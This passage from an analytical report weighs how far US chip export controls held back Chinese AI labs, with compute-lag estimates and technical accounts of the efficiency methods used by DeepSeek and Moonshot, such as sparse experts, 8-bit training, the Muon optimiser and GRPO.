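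China's chips are also divided among many developers. In an unconfirmed transcript of the DeepSeek investor meeting, published by The Low Down, Liang says that China has far too many companies building foundation models, while the United States has perhaps three, and that this spreads resources thin. By IFP's estimates, if the five leading Chinese developers pooled their chips, they would have about half as much compute as the average leading US developer and could carry out much larger training runs without importing more chips.

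The transcript doesn't support the claim that a talent shortage is the main cause. Liang says any shortage is temporary and has already eased, and Anthropic describes the talent at Chinese labs as world-class.

Since January 2026, the Chinese government has limited the supply of chips too. In April, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because Beijing had not let companies buy them, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. Chinese officials had told companies to avoid the chip unless they needed it. The shortage in 2026 is therefore partly a result of Chinese policy, although Beijing might not have discouraged imports if Washington had never restricted exports.

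Chips were probably the main limit for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which have large revenues from other businesses. The start-ups were short of both chips and money.

### What the labs might have trained

Allen thinks that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. The chips would have cost tens of billions of dollars, which no Chinese start-up could have afforded. Alibaba or ByteDance might have managed it, perhaps with state help.

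Spending data give a lower estimate. US data-centre investment in 2026 is almost six times the AI infrastructure investment that Rhodium Group expects from 13 Chinese firms. If a dollar bought the same amount of compute in both countries, the United States would have about six times as much as China. IFP estimates the actual ratio at 8 to 11, depending on whether it counts chips abroad. This leaves a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 unexplained, which could reflect the higher prices and worse chips that Chinese companies face under the controls.

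This estimate is very rough because it compares one year's spending with chips companies bought over several years, and the two spending totals don't cover quite the same things. It also leaves out any spending Chinese companies gave up because they couldn't get good chips, so the full effect could be considerably larger.

The next table shows how reductions of different sizes would affect the lags. It uses Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.8-fold a year for training compute outside China. For the capability lag, it also uses the earlier assumption that better methods triple the value of that compute each year.

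| Chinese runs without controls, relative to actual runs | Added to compute lag | Added to capability lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as large | 3 months | 2 months |
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 11 months | 6 months |
| 8 times | 16 months | 9 months |

If the last row were right, the controls would account for almost the whole January 2025 gap, which is implausible given the difference in spending. A factor of 1.4 to 1.9 would add three to five months to the compute lag and two or three months to the capability lag.

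An effect of only two or three months would be very hard to detect in benchmark results, because the capability lag has varied between four and 14 months since 2023. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the chip controls had "not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality", since Chinese models were close to US ones on standard tests, but a delay that short could easily go unnoticed in such tests.

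DeepSeek's next model is one known case of a delay. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei's chips delayed its training. DeepSeek had reportedly tried the chips at the urging of the Chinese authorities, so the US and Chinese governments both contributed to this delay too.

### Heim's argument about the whole ecosystem

Lennart Heim argues in a 2025 RAND commentary that the largest training run is a poor measure of the controls' effect. Labs use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can still concentrate enough of them on one important run. On this view, the controls mainly limit how many experiments Chinese labs can run, how many models they can train at once and how many customers they can serve.

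The argument explains how DeepSeek could train V3 on 2,048 chips while having far less compute than its US rivals. It also fits Moonshot's suspended subscriptions. It fits less well with the number of Chinese developers. Heim expects a shortage of compute to limit how many companies compete at the frontier, but Liang complains that China has too many.

If a country can always find enough chips for its most important run, as Heim argues, the controls should have little direct effect on the compute lag, which depends on that run. They could still lengthen the capability lag, because fewer experiments mean slower progress in methods. Heim expects the controls to have more effect as training clusters grow, since a small national supply cannot cover a run that needs hundreds of thousands of chips. Heim also predicted that China would probably match US model capabilities in 2025, but it did not.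 The controls may have affected China's best models more than Heim's argument implies, or another constraint, such as money, may have held those models back.

A common reply is that the controls leak too much to explain the US lead. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) calls hardware controls futile because major Chinese companies still got restricted chips and also trained leading models on unrestricted ones, such as the H20. Its main example is Tencent. More evidence of leaks has emerged since then. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) cites Chinese media reports from June 2026 that large technology companies were increasingly buying restricted B300s directly instead of through intermediaries.

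Heim accepts that the controls leaked badly, above all through the processors Huawei got from TSMC, but still thinks they substantially slowed China by raising its costs. Both can be true, because the leaks only partly offset the controls. Chinese buyers pay several times the US price, which they would have no reason to do if smuggling and foreign rental had fully replaced legal imports. But because of the leaks, it would be wrong to attribute the whole US lead to the controls.

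### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Even if the controls lengthened the lag at first, they could shorten it later by pushing China to make its own chips. Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "China is right behind us" and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, once about 90%, had fallen to 50%. Huang also warned that Nvidia would lose $5.5 billion from the restriction on the H20.

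Critics without Nvidia's stake make similar arguments. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) warned that broad restrictions could isolate US companies and open foreign markets to Chinese competitors. Benjamin Jensen, in CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, calls the restrictions "a delaying action at best". Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. Domestic companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, and CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast of 50% for 2026.

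Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before they were imposed. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that the controls made China's existing drive for self-sufficiency much harder by denying it essential tools and memory. Allen accepts that US actions increased China's desire for self-reliance. In 2019, before any significant US controls applied to it, the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work on replacing American technology. But Allen argues that wanting to advance faster is different from doing so. China also came to dominate solar cells without any US export controls to prompt it.

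Of the two main kinds of control, restrictions on finished chips give Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, but restrictions on chipmaking tools limit how many chips Huawei can supply. SMIC ordered an advanced lithography machine in 2018 but never received it. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC, if it had such machines.

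So far, the limits on supply seem to matter more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will remain three to four years behind through 2030. Extra customers can't help Huawei much while it lacks the memory and manufacturing capacity to serve its existing ones. They could matter more once that capacity grows.

The best causal evidence that controls stimulate innovation comes from a study of a 2007 US rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The US government had planned to restrict 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after the rule.

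Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to their earlier average, and companies did not make up the loss with imports from other countries. The companies' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their related patent applications.

These results make it plausible that the chip controls increased Chinese research too. But the government considered the 18 dropped categories' military importance and whether other countries sold them, so the choice was not random. Advanced chips are also unusually hard to replace, because making them depends on machines and materials from several countries. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) note in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that little empirical evidence exists even on how controls affect the finances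 of targeted companies. Liu and colleagues measured patents and research spending, which do not show whether a factory can mass-produce advanced chips.

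## How Chinese labs train with less compute

Chinese labs have published many ways to get more out of their chips. Sparse models and better optimisers raise compute efficiency, so a model needs fewer training operations to reach a given ability. Eight-bit arithmetic and faster communication leave the number of operations unchanged but let the same chips finish sooner. New forms of attention mostly reduce the resources needed to run a model on long texts. The largest gain in compute efficiency described below is about 2.5 times, which Moonshot reported for Kimi K3 over Kimi K2. That is slightly less than the threefold yearly progress that Epoch AI estimated for the whole field.

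### Sparse mixture-of-experts models

In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, one shared expert processes every token, and a router also sends each token to the eight highest-scoring of 256 other experts. The remaining 248 add no compute for that token but let the model store more information.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
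| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, or 1.8%. It uses a larger share of its parameters per token because the attention layers and two shared experts process every token.

If all of V3's parameters had been active, pre-training on the same text would have taken about 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, 18 times the actual number. The gain in compute efficiency is much smaller, because a model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would also be more capable. A fair test compares how much compute different designs need to reach the same performance.

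Moonshot ran such a test before training K2. It kept eight active experts and one shared one, varied the total number, and measured validation loss, the model's prediction error on text held out of training. More experts consistently lowered the loss at the same compute, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on Moonshot's report. Another set of notes, *论文专题讲解：Kimi K2* (2025), reports how much compute models with different ratios of total to active experts needed to reach the same loss. Compared with K2's ratio of 48, a model needed 1.15 times as much compute at V3's ratio of 32, 1.39 times as much at 16, and 1.69 times as much at eight. Each doubling of the number of experts therefore saved roughly a fifth of the training compute, and K2's higher ratio saved about 13% relative to V3's.

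The drawback is that the chips have to hold every expert in memory and send tokens to one another. The load can also become uneven, because an expert that receives more tokens gets more training, which leads the router to send it even more. Labs used to discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones by a small fixed amount. The bias changes where tokens go but not how much weight each expert's output gets.

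### Eight-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can multiply twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It used them for the three large matrix multiplications that account for the factor of six in the 6ND formula. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, it used 16 or 32 bits for the more sensitive parts, including attention, the router, the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers, and the master copy of the parameters.

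An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so rounding can cause serious errors. Software usually rescales a whole table of numbers so that the largest one fits the format, but a single very large number then pushes many of the others towards zero. DeepSeek rescaled small groups of numbers separately, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It used rows of 128 for the values passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

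The H800 also adds up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision. In DeepSeek's test on sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to 32-bit precision after every 128 products.

DeepSeek tested the method against 16-bit training on two smaller models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), its paper on hardware, gives their sizes as 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. Over about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result, a difference DeepSeek considers no larger than random variation between runs. DeepSeek did not train a 16-bit version of V3, so the difference at full scale is unknown, though V3's training run finished without any serious instability.

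It is also unclear how much time V3 saved by using 8-bit numbers. Doubling the speed of the main multiplications would at most halve the length of a run. But V3's training ran at an average of about 35% of the H800's peak 16-bit speed, and a well-run cluster can reach that percentage without 8-bit numbers.

DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 go further and store most of their experts' parameters in 4 bits. The labs introduced this format after pre-training, mainly to save memory when the models run. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers.

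### Communicating while calculating

DeepSeek spread V3's experts over groups of 64 chips in eight servers. At each mixture-of-experts layer, a token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must travel back. DeepSeek found that these transfers took about as long as the calculation. If the chips had alternated between the two, they would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

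The chips within a server exchanged data at 160 gigabytes a second over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, which the company had slowed to make the H800 legal to export. (The export rule's figures for link speed are higher partly because they count both directions.) The separate network between servers carried only 50 gigabytes a second.

DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, works on two batches of text at once, one in its forward pass and the other in its backward pass. While a chip calculates for one batch, it sends and receives data for the other. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token's data cross the slow network between servers once for each server, then travel over NVLink to the right chips. This traffic occupied 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, or about 15%.

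When communication and calculation take equally long, running them at the same time would halve the total time. DeepSeek says it overlapped nearly all the communication with calculation, but gives no measured speed-up for the whole run. DualPipe, the method it used, needs two copies of the model's parameters, which fit in memory because each chip held only a small share of the experts.

For V4, DeepSeek divided the experts into smaller groups so that a chip can start calculating for one group while data for the next are still arriving. This made running a model 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives without the technique, and up to 1.96 times as fast for tasks with small batches, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning. These figures do not cover pre-training.

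The V4 report also calculates how fast the links need to be. If a token's internal representation has *h* numbers and an expert's inner layer has *d*, processing the token takes 6*hd* operations and moving it takes 3*h* bytes. Communication can keep up as long as

chip speed / link speed ≤ 6*hd* / 3*h* = 2*d*

For V4-Pro, 2*d* is 6,144 operations per byte, so a chip running at V3's average speed of 340 trillion operations a second would need a link of about 55 gigabytes a second. The H800's NVLink is much faster than that, and the network between servers is close to that speed, so good scheduling can make up for much of the reduction in link speed.

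### Attention for long texts

When a model generates text, ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one. For each earlier token, the model stores a key, which it uses for the comparison, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. These stored keys and values, called the KV cache, grow with the text, and the chip has to reread them for every new token.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in 2024, shrinks the store of keys and values without changing the number of comparisons. A layer normally runs many attention heads side by side, each with its own keys and values. MLA compresses each token's keys and values into one short list of numbers and reconstructs them when needed. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a detailed reading of Moonshot's report, calculates the saving for K3, which also uses MLA. Ordinary attention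 with K3's 96 heads would store 49,152 bytes per token in each layer, while MLA stores 1,152, about 43 times less.

DeepSeek-V4 also reduces the number of comparisons, by alternating between two kinds of attention layer. The first kind merges the keys and values of every few tokens into a single entry. A small, fast scoring step, which uses 4-bit numbers, then selects the most relevant entries, and the model runs the full attention calculation only on those. DeepSeek introduced this selection step in V3.2. The second kind of layer merges far more tokens into each entry but compares the new token with all the entries. Both kinds also include the most recent tokens uncompressed, since those usually matter most.

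DeepSeek estimates that with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations as V3.2 to produce a token and 10% as much memory for the KV cache. It estimates that the smaller V4-Flash needs 10% as many operations and 7% as much memory as V3.2.

These savings depend on long texts. With a short prompt, V4-Pro needs more operations per token than V3.2 because it has about a third more active parameters. Pre-training gains little because it mostly uses short texts. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on texts about 4,000 tokens long. At that length, a rough calculation from V3's dimensions suggests that comparing tokens with each other took about an eighth of the operations, so even eliminating these comparisons would have saved no more than an eighth. Reinforcement learning can gain much more because reasoning models write very long answers. But most of the benefit goes to serving customers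 and to tasks such as reading a large codebase.

### The Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the algorithm that turns the errors in each batch into changes to the parameters. The standard one, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately, while Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. A matrix of changes combines several independent directions, and usually a few are much stronger than the rest. Muon makes them all about equally strong, so that the parameters also move along directions where they would otherwise barely change.

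Calculating these directions exactly would be slow, so Muon applies a formula repeatedly that moves every strength *σ* towards 1:

new *σ* = *aσ* + *bσ*³ + *cσ*⁵

DeepSeek-V4 uses ten rounds. The first eight use coefficients that bring the strengths close to 1 quickly but not precisely. The last two use *a* = 2, *b* = −1.5 and *c* = 0.5, which turn a strength of 0.9 into about 1.002 in one round. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very fast.

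Moonshot tested Muon in February 2025 on Moonlight, a small mixture-of-experts model, and found it about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* describes the changes that made the method work in larger runs, including tighter control over the size of each update. A twofold gain would be the largest from any single method described here, but it comes from Moonshot's own test, and such comparisons depend on how carefully the tester tunes both optimisers.

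In larger models, Muon sometimes made attention scores grow out of control. For Kimi K2, Moonshot added a step called QK-Clip, which shrinks the parameters that produce those scores when the scores get too large. K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in its loss. DeepSeek-V4 doesn't need this step because its attention design limits the scores. DeepSeek says its model learned faster and more stably with Muon, but gives no separate figure for the compute Muon saved.

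Muon may also make it harder to spread tokens evenly across experts. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports this effect in small experiments and cites an audit of released models. In the audit, some layers of Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5, which Moonshot and Z.ai trained with Muon, had a balancing bias that kept most tokens away from their highest-scoring expert. This almost never happened in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was also trained with Muon, so the problem seems avoidable.

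DeepSeek trained V3 with the AdamW optimizer but tried to get more from each token by training the model to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one. DeepSeek found that this improved benchmark results.

### Kimi K3's new components

K3 replaces most of its ordinary attention with Kimi Delta Attention, which needs no growing cache. Ordinary attention turns its comparison scores into weights with a calculation that involves all the scores at once. A simpler form, linear attention, uses the raw scores. If *q* is the new token's query and *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the key and value of earlier token *i*, the output is

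Σ (*q* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ = *q*ᵀ (Σ *k*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ)

The part in brackets on the right doesn't depend on the query, so the model can keep it as a single matrix, 128 by 128 numbers for each head in K3, and add to it as tokens arrive. This keeps the work per token the same however long the text is.

A fixed-size matrix can't hold a million tokens exactly, so Delta Attention controls what the matrix stores. For each new token, it first fades old information, at a separate rate for each of the 128 rows. It then removes whatever the matrix already returns for the new key and writes the new value. K3 keeps 24 MLA layers alongside 69 Delta Attention layers because some tasks require finding an exact detail far back in the text.

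With a million tokens of context, K3's caches take up about 28 gigabytes, compared with 107 gigabytes if all 93 layers used MLA. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the mixed design takes more memory than MLA alone. Moonshot first tried the mixed design in October 2025 in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Kimi Linear used up to 75% less memory and generated output up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

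For K3, Moonshot also made Delta Attention faster to train. The software processes 16 tokens together to use the chip's fast matrix units. On an H100, these can do about 990 trillion operations a second, compared with 67 trillion for the general-purpose units. Processing the tokens together requires dividing by the fading over all 16, and in Kimi Linear the result could become too large for a 16-bit number. K3 limits the fading to a factor of e⁵ per token, so the result over 16 tokens can't exceed e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴. That fits in the 16-bit format, so all the work can run on the matrix units.

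Attention Residuals change how information passes between layers. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers receive only that total. In K3, a layer can give different weights to the outputs of earlier groups of layers. This saves compute by reaching the same quality with less training, though Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls it the one new component that is not an efficiency tweak, since it improves the model rather than reducing the work in a calculation. In a test on the Kimi Linear design with 1.4 trillion tokens, the method matched the results of ordinary connections with 80% of the compute, according to BestHub's *Kimi’s Attention Residuals Swap a Decade-Old Residual Trick*.

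K3's 896 experts would also create heavy traffic between chips. Moonshot halved the data sent to each expert by compressing each token's representation from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. It also directly calculated the balancing bias that would give each expert its fair share of tokens, instead of adjusting the bias in small, fixed steps as DeepSeek did.

Even so, some experts can get too many tokens in a step, and every chip has to wait for the busiest one. If that chip has 1.5 times the average load, the average chip is idle for a third of the time. Moonshot's communication library, MoonEP, temporarily copies overloaded experts to chips with spare room, so that every chip processes exactly the same number of tokens. Moonshot proved that this is always possible if each chip has space for enough extra experts. With 896 experts on 64 chips, space for 14 extra experts per chip would be enough.

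MoonEP also saves memory. DeepSeek's equivalent library, DeepEP, has to reserve space on each chip in case every token is sent to it. With 64 chips, DeepEP needs about 64 times as much space for incoming tokens as MoonEP does. MoonEP doesn't reduce the number of training operations, so any time it saves comes on top of the 2.5-fold gain that Moonshot reports.

### What the 2.5-fold gain means

Moonshot AI's K3 design needed about 2.5 times less training compute than its K2 design to reach the same validation loss, based on curves of loss against compute that Moonshot fitted for each. Moonshot attributes the gain to K3's architecture, its sparser experts, and better training methods and data. Moonshot retuned the batch size, learning rate, model shape and number of tokens per parameter for the new design, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

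By this measure, K3's estimated 1.25 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations are equivalent to 3.1 to 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations with K2's methods. K3 used about four to eight times as much pre-training compute as K2, or 10 to 21 times as much effective compute after accounting for its better methods.

Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain is large but not unusual. K3 came out a year after K2, and Epoch AI estimates that the whole field gains about threefold a year. The gain is therefore evidence that Moonshot kept up with the field, not that it was ahead of US labs.

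Only part of the gain has been measured separately. If Attention Residuals helped K3 as much as they did in the earlier test, they account for a factor of 1.25. K3 has 56 experts for every active one, up from 48 in K2, which would save about 5% if the pattern from Moonshot's K2 experiments continued. This leaves a factor of about 1.9 for Delta Attention, a refined version of Muon, new data and better training settings. Muon itself isn't part of the gain, because K2 already used it.

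Outsiders can't easily check the 2.5-fold figure because Moonshot released K3's parameters and much of its software but not its training data. The figure also excludes post-training, and lower validation loss doesn't guarantee an equal improvement on useful tasks. Part of the gain could come from training data that more closely resemble the held-out text. Moonshot counted operations rather than chip time, so the reduction in chip time could be larger or smaller than 2.5-fold.

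### Cheaper reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm needs to know whether an answer was better than the model's usual attempt at that problem. The standard method, PPO, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the expected score. DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without this network, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. The model answers the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group:

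advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model gives eight answers, of which the two correct ones score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

GRPO trains without a value model, which can save a lot of compute if that model would have been as big as the main one. Generating a token, checking it against a reference copy and training on it take about ten operations per parameter. Running and training a value model would add about eight, so leaving it out saves up to 44% of the operations. It also saves the memory a second large network would need. The 44% is calculated rather than measured, and the saving in time is probably smaller because GRPO still has to generate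 answers, which is slow. A group of answers that are all right or all wrong contributes nothing to the training, because every advantage is zero.

DeepSeek used GRPO for V3, and for the specialist models that it later distilled into V4.

### Where the methods came from

Most of these methods extend earlier research, much of it American.

| Method | Earlier work | Chinese contribution |
|---|---|---|
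| Mixture-of-experts | Large sparse language models at Google, from 2017 | DeepSeek: smaller experts, shared experts, balancing by bias |
| 8-bit training | Nvidia's software and research from 2022 onwards | DeepSeek: finer rescaling, first use in a large open model |
| DualPipe | Scheduling methods from 2018 and 2023 | DeepSeek: pairing forward and backward passes to hide communication |
| Predicting extra tokens | Meta, 2024 | DeepSeek: predicting them in sequence |
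| MLA and compressed attention | Google's attention designs of 2017 and 2019 | DeepSeek: MLA in 2024, compressed attention in 2026 |
| Muon | Keller Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | Moonshot: changes for large models, QK-Clip |
| Delta Attention | Linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, the latter from MIT and Nvidia | Moonshot: a separate fading rate for each row |
| Attention Residuals | Residual connections, from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in 2015 | Moonshot: weighted access to earlier layers |
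| GRPO | PPO, from OpenAI in 2017 | DeepSeek: replacing the value model with a group average |

Chinese labs also borrow from each other. Moonshot's K3 uses MLA from DeepSeek-V2, and its balancing method refines the one in DeepSeek-V3, as *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* points out. DeepSeek adopted Moonshot's changes to Muon for V4, which let it reuse settings it had already tuned for AdamW.

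## Whether the controls caused the turn to efficient training

The export controls probably influenced some of the methods Chinese labs use to save compute. It is unknown whether the controls also made those labs improve faster, and there is no good evidence that any such improvement made up for the lost chips.

Writers often treat all this as one claim. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that the controls may be accelerating China's progress because engineers there are learning to use limited compute more efficiently. That argument combines three claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

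- The controls changed which methods Chinese labs chose. To show this, one has to know what the labs would have chosen if they could have bought any chip.
- The controls made Chinese efficiency improve faster than it otherwise would have. This also requires knowing the normal pace of improvement. A lab that moves engineers from preparing data to writing network software has changed its methods, but it may not improve any faster.
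- The controls therefore defeated their purpose. This requires comparing the gain in efficiency with the loss of compute. A lab that becomes 20% more efficient but has half as many chips is still 40% worse off.

### What the executives say

Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that the company could not simply scale up its compute. "That forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency," Zhang said (Gordon 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*).

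The reason given in the quotation is a shortage of compute, with no mention of what caused it. Moonshot is a start-up with a small fraction of OpenAI's revenue, so it would have had less compute than the leading US labs under any export rules. Claiming efficiency in public also makes a company look good.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, connected efficient training more closely to the controls. In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he complained about the chip bans and said DeepSeek studied new model structures to get more capability from limited resources. But he also gave a reason unrelated to chips. He estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result, with half of that gap coming from model structure and training and half from poorer use of data, so DeepSeek was trying to catch up with methods that already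 existed elsewhere.

Liang didn't mention the controls when he described the origin of multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for shrinking a model's working memory. He said a young researcher reviewed how attention designs had evolved and thought of an alternative, and a team then spent months making it work. Most other Chinese companies faced the same controls but copied the design of Meta's Llama models. Liang attributed the general lack of innovation to low confidence and poor organisation of talent. If he was right, a shortage of chips was not enough to make a lab invent new designs.

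By 2026 Liang was apparently claiming an advantage over US labs. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, he says they don't develop the ability to cut costs because they don't have to. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the meeting to 20 May. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

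The transcript also suggests that a shortage of money has similar effects. Liang says DeepSeek can't afford as much high-quality data labelling as US labs, so it labels the cheaper data first. Low prices in China also encourage efficiency. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports that Yao Shunyu of Tencent called Chinese businesses' willingness to pay weak. When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, it charged one yuan per million tokens and set off a price war. A company in such a market has good reason to make its models cheap to run, whether or not it can import chips.

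### What economic theory predicts

Economists call the idea behind the first two claims induced innovation. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, companies look for inventions that use less of it. Later critics replied that a company gains from any cut in its total costs, no matter which input it uses less of.

Daron Acemoglu developed the modern version, in which inventors pursue profit. Profit depends on both the price of the inputs an invention saves and how widely people can use it. In a 2010 paper, he showed that labour scarcity encourages innovation if new technology makes an extra worker less valuable, but discourages innovation if it makes an extra worker more valuable.

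The theory makes no clear prediction about chips. A model's ability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute (compute times efficiency), so doubling efficiency raises ability by about the same amount whether a lab has 2,000 chips or 200,000. A chip shortage doesn't make that gain larger, but it does prevent a lab from buying more chips instead, so the lab may put more of its money and attention into better methods. But labs also need chips to test new methods, so the shortage makes research harder.

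Liu and colleagues' study of the 2007 US export rule provides evidence of induced innovation outside AI. Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products increased their patent applications by 65% in related technologies and by 42% in other technologies, so they were not simply moving research from one field to another. The increase was concentrated among companies not owned by the state, a group that includes most of the leading AI labs.

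*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a similar study of 30 semiconductor companies, in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. The paper also says that hardware limits forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods. But chip companies and importers of industrial goods are a poor guide to AI labs, and neither patents nor research spending measures how much compute a model needs.

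### Designs fitted to the H800

DeepSeek-V3's training is more direct evidence that the controls affected engineering choices. DeepSeek set aside part of each H800 for communication and scheduled calculations around the transfers, partly to make up for the chip's reduced link speed. It would have had less reason to do this with H100s.

The rule does not account for all of the design. The design's limit of four servers per token mainly reduced traffic on the network between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed. A lab with H100s on the same network would have faced the same bottleneck.

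DeepSeek's engineers had also worked around weak connections before the controls existed, in the A100 cluster they built for the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2021, so they already knew how to solve the kind of problem the H800 posed. In testimony to Congress, Allen traced some of DeepSeek's methods to High-Flyer's experience in getting the most out of its computers.

The export-control thresholds reviewed in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) restrict a chip's processing performance but not the size or speed of its memory. If those thresholds had shaped model design, Chinese labs should have saved arithmetic and used memory freely. Their sparse models do this, since they keep many idle parameters in memory to reduce the arithmetic for each token, but their new forms of attention mostly save memory. The methods therefore look more like a response to a general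 shortage of computing power, or to pressure on prices, than to the particular limits in the rules.

### What Chinese researchers published

The most direct empirical study of the controls' effect on research is by Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for terms linked to saving compute, such as "quantization", "KV cache" and "GPU-hours", and sorted the papers into six topics. They counted papers by the countries of the authors' institutions. For each topic, they then calculated how far the difference between China and the United States had moved since the third quarter of 2022, just before the first chip controls:

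change = (China − US) now − (China − US) in the third quarter of 2022

The difference moved in China's favour. Jin and colleagues name compression, inference, small-scale fine-tuning and running models on devices such as phones as areas of growth. They do not name training efficiency, which was also one of the six topics and is the most relevant here.

The measure counts papers rather than measuring their share of each country's research, so it can rise even if neither country's emphasis changes. Suppose both countries start with 1,000 AI papers a quarter, and a tenth of each country's papers are always about efficiency. If China grows to 3,000 papers and the United States to 1,500, the difference in efficiency papers rises from zero to 150. Something like this may have happened, because Jin and colleagues also find that China became the world's largest publisher of AI research.

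The data include only three quarters before the controls, too few to show whether Chinese research was already moving toward efficient training. The release of ChatGPT soon after the first rule also drew researchers everywhere into work on large language models, which are expensive to run. A stronger study would compare shares of research over a longer period and include countries that had little compute but faced no controls.

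Jin and colleagues also measured how often developers copied public software projects on GitHub around four US policy announcements, three of them export controls. For projects related to language models, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. The increase was largest around the chip controls.

Jin and colleagues inferred developers' locations from the time of day, counting activity before 18:00 as Chinese and later activity as American. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's usually are, this counted the whole European working day as Chinese. The last announcement, on 2 December 2024, also came about three weeks before the release of DeepSeek-V3, which would have encouraged copying regardless of the controls. In any case, copying software is evidence of interest in open models, but it is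 little evidence of how labs train them. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations.

### Whether DeepSeek beat the trend

If the controls had greatly sped up Chinese efficiency gains, the cost of training Chinese models should have fallen faster than the general trend. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek-V3 was "on-trend at best".

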